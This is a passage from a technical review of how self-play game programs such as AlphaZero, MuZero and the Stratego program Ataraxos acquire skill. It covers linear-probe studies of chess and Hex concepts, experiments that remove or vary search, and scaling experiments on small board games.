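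The opening lagged only a little, and the two later bands improved at almost the same rate. The lag was partly accidental, because early in the run the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the practice games became short and repetitive. Tian and colleagues call the backward trend weak. They think the network probably learns the easy positions quickly at every stage of the game and then works on the hard ones.

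That is substantial evidence against the simple version of the theory, but it does not refute it. Go games can last more than 200 moves, so a band that stops at move 180 may miss the end of the game, where the prediction is strongest. A network that generalises well could also apply what it learns from late positions to early ones almost at once, perhaps too quickly for this test to detect.

Learning was also less smooth in ELF OpenGo than it had appeared to be in AlphaGo Zero. ELF OpenGo's rating rose steadily when Tian and colleagues compared each checkpoint only with the one before, but a tournament among all the checkpoints showed a decline between steps 300,000 and 400,000. The program's strength against fixed opponents also varied noticeably from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training.

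### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

Silver and colleagues published the first of two timelines for AlphaZero in 2017, with 700,000 training steps for each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the second in *AlphaZero* (2018), along with the full evaluation.

| Game | Program overtaken | 2017 timeline | 2018 timeline | Length of full run (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours (300,000 steps) | 4 hours | 9 hours |
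| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | under 2 hours (110,000 steps) | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 8 hours (165,000 steps) | 30 hours | 13 days |

The figures for Go differ by a factor of almost four. The number of hours depends on the hardware and how fast it produces games, so training steps are usually a better measure of training progress. The chess research below uses training steps.

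The 2017 paper also charted how often AlphaZero played the 12 most popular human chess openings, each with over 100,000 games in an online database, during training. AlphaZero played all 12 frequently in self-play. The 2018 account adds that AlphaZero would sacrifice pieces early in a game for gains that came only much later, a clear example of strategic ability. Neither source dates the first such sacrifice, and finding out when ideas of this kind appear requires a closer look at the checkpoints.

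### How a linear probe works

When a position passes through a network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 layers in its main body, with 16,384 activations in each. A linear probe tests whether one can read a given concept off such a list with simple arithmetic. The researcher takes many positions, calculates the concept for each one (say, how safe the king is), and looks for weights w and a constant b that make

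w · z + b

as close as possible to the concept's value, where z is the list of activations. The researcher then tries the probe on positions it was not fitted to. For graded concepts the usual score is

r² = 1 - Σ(true value - prediction)² / Σ(true value - average value)².

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A probe that scores 0.75 has a quarter of the squared error of always guessing the average.

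A high probe score doesn't always show that the network has learned a concept. The board it receives already contains all the available information about the position, and its layers can lose some of that information but can't add any. A probe therefore measures how easy the information is to read at a given layer. Some concepts are easy to read from the start. For example, a probe can get the number of pieces a player has from the raw board, before the network is trained. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights may also compute the answer itself.

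Control tasks guard against this. One control fits the same kind of probe to the raw board, and any accuracy the network's probe has beyond that must come from the network's processing. Another trains the probe to predict random numbers, which shows how well it can do by fitting alone. A third shuffles the cells of every board in the same way, so the information survives but the shapes no longer mean anything in the game. If a probe does as well on shuffled boards as on real ones, its success is weak evidence that the network understands the game.

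### Chess concepts and the burst near step 32,000

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied such probes across a run of one million training steps. They tested for concepts from Stockfish's handwritten scoring formula, such as material (the total worth of a side's pieces), mobility and king safety, and for 116 of their own, such as pins, forks and details of pawn structure. They fitted probes for each concept at every layer and at many checkpoints, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. The positions stayed the same throughout, so a rising probe score had to reflect a change in the network.

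Probe accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. The probe for Stockfish's total score did very poorly at first, improved substantially only after 16,000 steps, passed an r² of 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000, and levelled off at 128,000. Other concepts followed the same pattern. The bishop pair, however, was clearest very late in training, according to the summary of this work in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026). Several pawn concepts never became readable.

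A concept that can be read from the network may not affect its judgement of a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the network's value from a handful of Stockfish concepts, and tracked how the weight of each concept changed during training. Material began to count first, at 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000 steps. The amount of space a side controls began to count late and never carried much weight. In a separate test with simple piece counts, the relative values of the pieces had settled close to the textbook ones by about 128,000 steps. Human beginners also start with material, so the program's order matches the human one here, unlike with ladders.

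Opening play changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the raw network gave all of White's 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Standard openings took over between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Moving the king's pawn two squares, written 1. e4, went from one option among many to a fully accepted move in about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. The combined probability of Black's four most familiar replies to it rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues think that the network first needed a rough estimate of what pieces are worth, because until then it could not turn the advantage from a good opening into wins.

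This is the best evidence so far for abrupt emergence, though how abrupt it looks depends on the scale used. The window from 25,000 to 60,000 steps is only 3.5% of one million steps, but the network's total training more than doubles during it. McGrath and colleagues also point out that the change would come earlier or later if the program refreshed its self-play network at a different rate.

The probe scores for these concepts levelled off well before the program stopped improving. In the 2017 run, which had similar settings, AlphaZero needed 300,000 steps to overtake Stockfish, more than twice as many as the probe scores took to level off. In Go, ELF OpenGo's agreement with professional moves stopped rising at about 46% after 125,000 steps, but the program did not match the prototype that had beaten the professionals until roughly step 1,000,000. The human concepts and professional moves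 used as measures seem to miss much of what takes these programs from competent to superhuman play.

### A grandmaster's reading of the checkpoints

Kramnik examined the early checkpoints by eye, before he had seen the probe results. He received 100 randomly chosen games from each of three pairings and described how the players differed:

- **16,000 against 32,000 steps.** The earlier player had only a crude idea of what pieces are worth and lost material in complicated exchanges. The later one had a solid grasp of it.
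- **32,000 against 64,000 steps.** The main difference was king safety. The earlier player underestimated the later one's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and it overestimated its own attacks.
- **64,000 against 128,000 steps.** The later player could tell much better which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

By this account, the network began using long-term sacrifices effectively somewhere between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, shortly after it had learned the value of what it was giving up. This is one expert's judgement, but it agrees well with the probe results, which he had not seen.

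Kramnik also had the impression that tactical skill came before positional skill, meaning the ability to gradually improve one's pieces and pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because the prior is nearly even early in training, so the search spreads its simulations over many moves and stays shallow. As the prior sharpens, the same number of simulations goes deeper, and only then can the search reach the consequences of quiet moves.

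McGrath and colleagues tested whether positional skill lags by having checkpoints play each other from ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, with 1,000 games per set. If it lags, the later checkpoint should gain less in the positional openings, and it did. The 64,000-step player led the 32,000-step player by 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. The 128,000-step player led the 64,000-step player by 152 and 123 points, respectively. The researchers treat this only as circumstantial evidence.

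The evidence is even weaker than that, because positional openings produce more draws, and draws reduce Elo differences. The result reverses when draws are excluded, with the 128,000-step player winning 91% of the decisive games in the positional openings and 81% in the tactical ones. The earlier pairing shows a smaller difference in the same direction (98% and 95%). It is still unclear whether tactical or positional skill is learned first.

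### Two runs, four runs and five centuries

When McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second training run, the concepts developed in much the same way. That makes it less likely that the sequence was a fluke of one random start. Specific opening choices were less stable. The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest chess openings, and Black has two main replies to it. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with these probabilities:

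| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

The replies are about equally good, so little pushed the runs towards the same answer. Each run still settled firmly on one of them. A self-trained program can therefore develop a strong preference by chance during training, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero took up and dropped.

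The program also came to favour the Berlin defence differently from human players. Humans long thought it slightly worse than the pawn move, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. The training runs that preferred it did so soon after learning the basics.

The larger contrast is that AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while those in recorded human games became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this spread in bits, where 0 means that everyone plays the same move and 4.32 means that all 20 moves are equally likely. AlphaZero's spread fell from 4.32 bits to between 2.76 and 3.02, depending on the run. The human spread rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone opened with 1. e4, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is rough because only 135 recorded games survive from before 1800, and the noise added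 in self-play keeps AlphaZero's spread artificially wide.

### Hex: can the program use what it represents?

A concept can be present in a network without affecting any move. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) therefore paired probes with tests of play in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The researchers tested an AlphaZero-style program on nine concepts from Hex manuals, using a 9 × 9 board and 21 checkpoints.

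Seven of the concepts help a player connect. The simplest is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other, so the opponent cannot break the link. The remaining two concepts, dead cells and captured cells, are places where a move is wasted.

For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept. Boards without the concept had the same number of stones, with the relevant ones scattered. They subtracted each probe's accuracy on shuffled boards from its accuracy on real ones. Raw accuracy was high for the two ladder concepts (Hex has its own version of the ladder), but it meant little because the probes did nearly as well on shuffled boards. This may be because Hex ladders run along the edge and take few forms.

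The tests of play gave the program 100 boards per concept. For the seven connecting concepts, it had to find the right replies or lose the game. By the end of training it could use all seven. Most of the improvement came after about the halfway point, and the full program, with search, began to pass before the network alone did. Probe accuracy started to rise later still. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network then learns it by imitating the search. The reverse order was possible, because the network also learns from game results and might have picked up a concept before the search used it.

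The finding fits the theory of the loop, but the tests give the search an advantage. In the bridge test, the correct reply wins immediately, so a search can find it from the rules without any concept of a bridge. Lovering and colleagues admit that all their connecting tests could be measuring a single skill, stopping an opponent who is about to win. The claim about timing also compares a 5% rise in passed tests with a 5% rise in probe accuracy, which aren't obviously equal amounts of learning.

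The program's score for the correct move started to climb well before the program began to choose that move. For the bridge, play became reliable about 60% of the way through training. In a case like this, a pass-or-fail test shows a late jump even though the scores had been rising for a while.

Concepts also developed in a less clear order in Hex than in chess, with simple and complex ones emerging side by side. Probes could detect even the board's layout (which cells touch which) only at about the same time as the concepts that depend on it.

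At the end of training, the program still wasted moves by filling useless cells in about a quarter of the relevant tests. The training reward depends only on who wins, so a slow win is worth as much as a quick one. In one position that Lovering and colleagues examined, the program rated nearly every move as almost certain to win, and it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. In some of the failed tests, the program may therefore have recognized that a cell was useless and filled it anyway because doing so didn't threaten its win. The test can't distinguish these cases from ones where the program didn't recognize that the cell was useless.

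### What a probe can miss

Even a well-controlled probe finds only a correlation. The network may be representing something that usually accompanies king safety rather than king safety itself. A direct test is to change the activations and see whether the moves change, as researchers have since done with Leela Chess Zero. McGrath and colleagues explain that this is difficult in chess because its concepts are interdependent. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen away so that it can't be captured would also put the king in check.

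Researchers also choose which concepts to probe for, so a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues broke the trained network's activations into 720 recurring patterns without using a list of concepts. Some made sense, such as one showing how many enemy pieces could reach each square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Later researchers have extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught some to grandmasters.

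The choice of positions also matters. McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games, which familiar concepts fit well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a large network that plays standard chess at a rating of about 2750 without search. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, its play falls to near amateur level. The network did not learn by self-play, so the result may not carry over to AlphaZero, but it shows that apparent understanding can depend heavily on familiar positions.

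Recent probing work has mostly shifted from when a concept appears in training to where it sits in a finished network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tracks Stockfish's concepts through the layers of a chess network and finds that most hold steady between layers 6 and 10, the same layers where the network's playing strength stops improving. The evidence on timing still comes from a handful of runs. McGrath and colleagues probed two, both with settings tuned for strength, and chose not to study weaker configurations. These records don't show whether a run that ended up weak would have gone through the same stages more slowly or through different ones.

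## Experiments that remove or vary the search

In the Hex study by Lovering and colleagues, the full program began to use a concept before its raw network did, which suggests that the search finds a skill and the network then copies it. Researchers can test this more directly by removing the search. During training, search produces the targets that the network learns to imitate, and during a match it chooses the moves, so a program that plays a match without search may still have learned all its skills from search during training.

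### Choosing moves in a match

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament both with its search and as a raw network. The network came from the 40-day training run, and the programs had 5 seconds per move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |

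Search adds 2,130 Elo points here. By the Elo formula, the raw network should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It is still a strong player, only 89 points behind the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search on 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion Fan Hui.

The 2,130-point gap between the full AlphaGo Zero program and its raw network does not measure how much of the program's skill came from search. Both players use the same network, which learned from searches in its practice games, so removing search from the match does not remove its effect on training. The players also use very different amounts of computation, since the raw network evaluates one position per move while the full program evaluates positions for 5 seconds.

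Silver and colleagues varied AlphaZero's thinking time in chess and shogi. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish or the shogi program Elmo did, although AlphaZero examined far fewer positions. These gains show that its network had not already learned everything the search could find.

Search also depends heavily on the network that guides it. Anthony and colleagues started with a plain tree search for Hex that evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. When they added a trained network, the search won 97% of games against the original but took about twice as long. When they instead used the extra time to run twice as many simulations without the network, the search won only 56%.

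### MuZero's learned model

In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules inside the search with a network made of three connected parts:

- The representation function turns the current board into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

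MCTS then runs much as before, except that it steps from one hidden state to the next. A hidden state doesn't have to contain a recognisable board, because training only requires that the predicted policies, values and rewards match the search targets and results from the real game, up to five moves ahead. MuZero's search gets no definite signal that a game is over, so it may carry on past a checkmate. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result when this happens.

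The informal theory of how long-range skill builds up starts from finished games, which the rules score correctly. MuZero's search never receives those scores, but its network learns from the real result of each practice game. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, which suggests that long-range skill can develop without exact rules in the search, as long as the training data contain true results.

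In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero despite using 16 blocks of layers per evaluation to AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the search tree may store useful intermediate results, so that each use of the dynamics function deepens the program's analysis of the position. If so, part of the benefit of search comes from running more network layers rather than from comparing alternative moves.

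In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, and its play kept improving as the search time was raised to 10 seconds. Over that range, it matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari video games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. MuZero even played well there with a single simulation, which is equivalent to following the raw network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search. They also suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for Atari than for Go, which would limit the gains from longer searches.

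### Search as a source of training targets

Anthony and colleagues tested the role of search in training by comparing networks that learned with and without it on a 9 × 9 Hex board. One group learned by expert iteration, in which a tree search supplies the training targets. The other used REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method that changes the network's move probabilities directly according to the results of its games. REINFORCE makes all the winner's moves more likely and all the loser's moves less likely, so a blunder in a won game gets the same credit as the move that won it. A tree search can instead compare the moves available in a single position.

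Expert iteration produced stronger networks and did so faster, averaged over five training runs. It also improved steadily, with little variation between runs. Both groups used the same network design, and neither used a value network.

However, both groups started from a network that had already learned to imitate a tree search, so the experiment compares two ways of improving such a network and can't show whether REINFORCE alone could have produced it. The experiment also used the policy-gradient method from the 2016 AlphaGo paper, and later versions are much better.

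Schrittwieser and colleagues made a similar comparison in the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*. They replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action without a tree search, and also removed the search from play. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a much lower score. It matched the final score of R2D2, the strongest earlier Atari program of this type, so a poor implementation of Q-learning probably doesn't explain the gap. Search during play adds little in *Ms. Pacman*, so most of the difference probably arose in training.

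A program can also use search to learn more from games it has already played. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, searches old positions again with its latest network, which gives it new training targets without new games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, it reached a median of 731% across 57 Atari games. The best earlier program that learned without a model reached 431% from the same amount of play. The two programs also differ in other ways, so search may not account for the whole gap.

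Training can work with very small searches. In *Ms. Pacman*, MuZero learned an effective policy with six simulations a move, too few to try all eight actions, although networks trained with more simulations improved faster and scored much higher. Danihelka and colleagues trained a 9 × 9 Go program with only two simulations a move.

### Removing one use of search at a time

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic study of this kind. It distinguishes using search to compute training targets from using it to choose moves in practice games. Choosing moves with search matters because better play leads to different positions, and those become the training data.

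Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks: 9 × 9 Go, Sokoban, two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man and three tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The baseline program used no search to choose moves and computed its training targets by looking only one step ahead. The researchers then added tree search for one purpose at a time.

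The table gives each version's score when it plays without search after training. On this scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full MuZero, which also searches when choosing moves, scores 100.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for practice moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 0 | 28 | 33 |
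| *Ms. Pacman* | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Simplified Pac-Man | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| *Hero* (Atari) | 92 | 109 | 100 |
| Cheetah (running) | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

Using search in both parts of training raised the median score from the baseline's 47 to 90, and also using it at move time added only 10 more points. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search is most useful during training.

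That summary fits most of the eight tasks, but Go, the only board game in the set, is one of two exceptions. The full program won 72% of its games against Pachi, a Go program of strong amateur level, but only 40% when it played without search. Search at move time therefore accounted for almost half the score. Sokoban also seems to require planning, but it depended much less than Go on search at move time and much more on search to produce training targets. The program solved no Sokoban puzzles when it used search only to choose moves during training.

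Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the training searches while keeping the number of simulations the same. In most tasks, the limit made little difference to the raw network's performance. Even in Go and Sokoban, training with searches only two steps deep produced a reasonably good player. This fits the theory that many rounds of short searches can build up a long horizon.

Search depth matters in Go, where it was more closely linked to strength than in any other task, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean that every increase in depth brought an increase in strength). Go was also the only task in which it helped to keep balancing promising moves against untried ones deep inside the tree. In the others, it was enough to do this at the first move and then sample moves from the policy. In the simplified Pac-Man game, deeper searches made the trained network worse.

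More simulations during training generally helped, but too many hurt performance in several tasks. At move time, raising the number to 625 lowered the median score by about 5 points from the usual setting. Errors in the learned model may explain the drop, since they add up over a sequence of simulated moves. Yet replacing the model with a perfect simulator improved the median by only about 2 points.

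Replacing MCTS with breadth-first search caused a far larger drop. Breadth-first search tries every move at one depth before going deeper and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search of five simulations evaluates each action once and chooses the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy with no search.

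The likely cause is that the network's values are unreliable for moves its policy rarely makes, because those moves seldom appear in the training data. MCTS mostly avoids the problem by following the policy's prior. The search therefore improves on the network only while it stays fairly close to the moves the network already prefers.

Search also couldn't fully make up for missing experience. Hamrick and colleagues trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the simplified Pac-Man game and then tested them on new ones. Searching with a perfect simulator recovered some of the performance lost on the new mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of a program trained directly on them.

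### Copying a search into a network

Some networks play strong chess with no search at move time. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained one such network, a transformer (the type used in language models), on Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions. People sometimes cite such results as evidence that strong chess doesn't need search.

Stockfish is a search program, and its evaluations depend on the lines it has examined. A network trained on those evaluations learns to predict what a search would find, which is called distillation. The search still took place, when Stockfish produced the training data. AlphaGo Zero's raw network is also distilled from search, but the search it learned from improved as the network did.

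Anthony and colleagues measured how much of a search's playing strength a network can learn. They trained a network on the move choices of a plain tree search in 400,000 Hex positions, with 10,000 simulations a move. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. These games alone don't show how much search contributed, since it had produced all of the network's training targets.

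In the same study, expert iteration later produced networks that, playing without search, comfortably beat the full search programs from earlier in training. Training can therefore replace a given amount of search at move time, and researchers use scaling experiments to estimate how much training this takes. The new network also makes a stronger search possible, and AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much search can still add to the network's playing strength.

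Distillation shows that a network can store long-range judgement and use it in a single pass. It does not show whether the network recognises familiar patterns or works through future moves inside its layers. Researchers have investigated this question by changing the network's internal activity. Showing that search was unnecessary for acquiring the skill would require a network that never learned from a search.

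### Long games without tree search

Several programs have reached expert level without tree search in games other than chess and Go. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the video game *StarCraft II*, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2*. Both games require plans whose benefits appear many minutes later. AlphaStar first learned from human games, however, so its strategies can't be attributed to self-play alone.

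Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) give cleaner evidence in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They used policy-gradient self-play to train a transformer on *Generals.io*, a real-time strategy game in which players can't see everything their opponents do. The only reward was for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder.

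Stratego is a harder test of long-range play. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, whose ranks stay hidden until they fight, and tries to capture the enemy flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and a game can last over 1,000 moves. Ordinary MCTS doesn't suit Stratego because it requires a known current position. The best move also depends on what the opponent can infer. A bluff stops working if a player always uses it, so good play has to be partly random.

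*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepNash, which learned by self-play without looking ahead. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it had a single network with separate outputs for judging the position, placing the pieces, choosing a piece to move and choosing its destination. DeepNash reached third place on Gravon, an online Stratego platform.

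Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, argue that this ranking overstates DeepNash's strength. By then most players had left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 listed only 25 people, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program, but they support their argument with specific results. DeepNash was strong, but probably weaker than the best humans.

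### Ataraxos

Unlike AlphaZero, the rival program Ataraxos trains without search and uses it only to choose its moves after training. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them, both from scratch. During training, their moves come directly from the networks' policies.

Hidden information makes self-play prone to cycling between strategies, as in rock paper scissors. To prevent this, Sokota and colleagues penalised the networks for becoming too predictable and limited how much each training step could change them. Both the penalty and the step size started large and shrank as play improved. Training also skipped moves whose results were close to the program's predictions, which cut the time per round by a factor of about 2.5 and made the final program stronger.

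When it is time to move, Ataraxos searches in four steps:

1. A third network, trained to guess hidden pieces, samples boards that the program might be facing.
2. For each possible move, the program plays on from those boards. The move network chooses for both sides, up to 40 turns ahead.
3. It averages the predicted values of the resulting positions to get an estimate q for each move.
4. It adjusts the move network's policy in favour of moves with higher estimates, and draws its move at random from the adjusted policy.

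In the last step, the program looks for the policy y that maximises

q·y - 0.02 · KL(y, P) - 0.002 · KL(y, m).

The first term rewards high values and the second penalises departures from the network's policy, P, as in the formula that Grill and colleagues found to underlie AlphaGo Zero's visit counts. The third term keeps the program's play from becoming too predictable by drawing it towards m, a policy that picks a random movable piece and then a random move for it.

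In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more weeks at number one than any other player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him. Zewe (2026) reported for MIT, in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026.

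The training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. Neither program used search in training, so search can't explain the saving.

The match result doesn't show how much the search contributed, because Ataraxos used it in every game. Sokota and colleagues tested that separately:

| Version of Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Elo |
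|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Search used in the match | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Shallower search (10 turns) with a fifth as many continuations | 0.26 | 2169 |
| Search with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent had moved at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Search with no penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

In Stratego, search added 123 Elo points, enough to score about 67% against the network alone. It took about 300 times as much computation per move. A faster search achieved more than half of the gain in a fifth of the time. The gain is much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points, but the two figures come from different games and scales, and chance and bluffing reduce rating gaps in Stratego.

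The last row matches what Hamrick and colleagues found with breadth-first search. The search played far worse than the network alone when it lacked the penalty that kept it near the network's policy. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had learned to exploit quirks of the move network, which played the opponent's side in every simulated game, and that real opponents did not share those quirks.

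The program also played Barrage, a shorter variant of Stratego with fewer pieces. The network alone won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. Against Niemeijer, who was first, it won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, it then won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, raising its score from 55% to 67%. A difference of that size could be chance over 50 games, though Niemeijer had an advantage in the second series, having already studied the program's style. In a test of 10,000 deals of the card game dou dizhu, the program with search clearly beat the version without it, but the network alone had already beaten the previous best program.

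The games against Niemeijer in full Stratego lasted 165 to 1,420 moves. A search of 40 turns covers only a small part of such a game, so most of the long-range judgement must have come from the network, which had learned it without search.

### The cost of search in training

Generating training data with search takes a lot of computation. AlphaZero used 5,000 processors to play its practice games and 64, of a newer generation, to train the network on them. For board games, MuZero used 1,000 processors for play and 16 for training. It ran 800 simulations per move, which meant running its network about 800 times. A program that trained without search could therefore play hundreds of times as many games on the same hardware.

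A fair comparison would give each version the same amount of computation, but most of the experiments didn't. Hamrick and colleagues gave every version the same number of training steps, and Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the amount of training equal in *Ms. Pacman*, so the versions with more search could use more computation. Anthony and colleagues came closer in Hex by counting how often each method ran its network, but they left out the random games that the search played to evaluate positions. Judging by how much the network slowed the search down, this uncounted work took about half the time.

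When Sokota and colleagues designed Ataraxos, they tried generating practice games with search and found that the slowdown outweighed the benefits, although they tried only some methods and give no figures. They suggest that the number of games may matter more than their quality in Stratego, because the program has to learn how to play from so many combinations of starting arrangements. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games and DeepNash on 5.5 billion, compared with 29 million in AlphaGo Zero's longer run.

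Chess and Go may be different because a single forced line can decide a game, and a network that learns only from final results may need a great many games to discover which move mattered. None of these studies tested this by training a chess or Go program from random play, without search, using about as much computation as AlphaZero did. The existing experiments are good evidence that search makes learning efficient in these games, but they can't establish that it is necessary.

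## Scaling experiments: whether ability grows smoothly or in jumps

A scaling experiment trains many versions of one program, varying the size of the network or the amount of computation, and compares how well the versions play. If strategic ability grows in jumps, playing strength should stay flat and then rise sharply. Training hundreds of full-sized Go programs is too expensive, so researchers have run these experiments on smaller games. Some of those games have programs that play perfectly, which provide a fixed standard for comparison.

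### Hex from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints and played them against each other in pairs, with 1,024 games per pair. Perfect play, by the program MoHex, was set at 0 on the Elo scale, and the best networks matched it.

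For each amount of training computation, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached. The resulting curve has the same shape on every board. It is flat while no network does better than random play, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, and levels off at perfect play. Three numbers describe it:

- On the rising part, ten times more computation adds about 500 Elo points.
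- Each step up in board size multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about 7.
- Each step up multiplies the computation needed to improve on random play at all by about 4.

The last figure is the least certain. Jones's coefficients for the fitted curve agree with the factor of 7, but they imply a factor of about 2 for moving beyond random play.

Jones looked for spikes at particular amounts of computation, which might mean that the network had reached a key insight, and at particular board sizes, which might mean that the insight only exists in games of a certain complexity. Neither kind appeared. Curves fitted to the small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the prediction error shrank quickly as Jones added more small boards to the fit. The playing strength of these programs therefore grew smoothly and predictably, although Jones adds that this could be peculiar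 to Hex and its simple rules.

The method does tend to produce smooth curves, because it plots only the highest rating among the 200 networks at each point. If one network stalls and then improves suddenly, another has probably filled the gap, so the jump doesn't appear in the curve. The curve does bend sharply where play first becomes better than random, but the climb after that is gradual. On the 9 × 9 board, the fitted climb from random to perfect play covers almost 1,900 Elo points and takes several thousand times more computation.

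### Exchanging training for search

Jones trained and rated these networks with searches of 64 simulations a move, then rated some of the 9 × 9 networks again with searches of 1 to 512 simulations. Ratings rose along an S-shaped curve as the search grew, again without spikes. Ten times more computation in training cut the computation needed at move time for a given level of play by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single evaluation.

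A program that needs 450 simulations a move to reach some rating would need about 30 after ten times more training, and about 2 after a hundred times more, as long as the network stays the same size. The extra training still takes far more computation than it saves on any one move, so it is worthwhile only if the program will play a great many games. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation at move time than in training, and suggests that the difference arises because a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

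### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained every configuration six times from different random starts. Their analysis replaces a player's Elo rating r with a playing strength γ, where

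r = 400 log₁₀ γ,

and a player's expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If strength grows as a power α of some quantity X, such as network size, then each tenfold increase in X adds 400α Elo points. Player i's expected score against player j is

1 / (1 + (X_j / X_i)^α).

The two games gave almost the same exponents:

| Relationship | Connect Four | Pentago |
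|---|---|---|
| Strength and network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength and training computation, at the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best network size and training computation | 0.62 | 0.63 |

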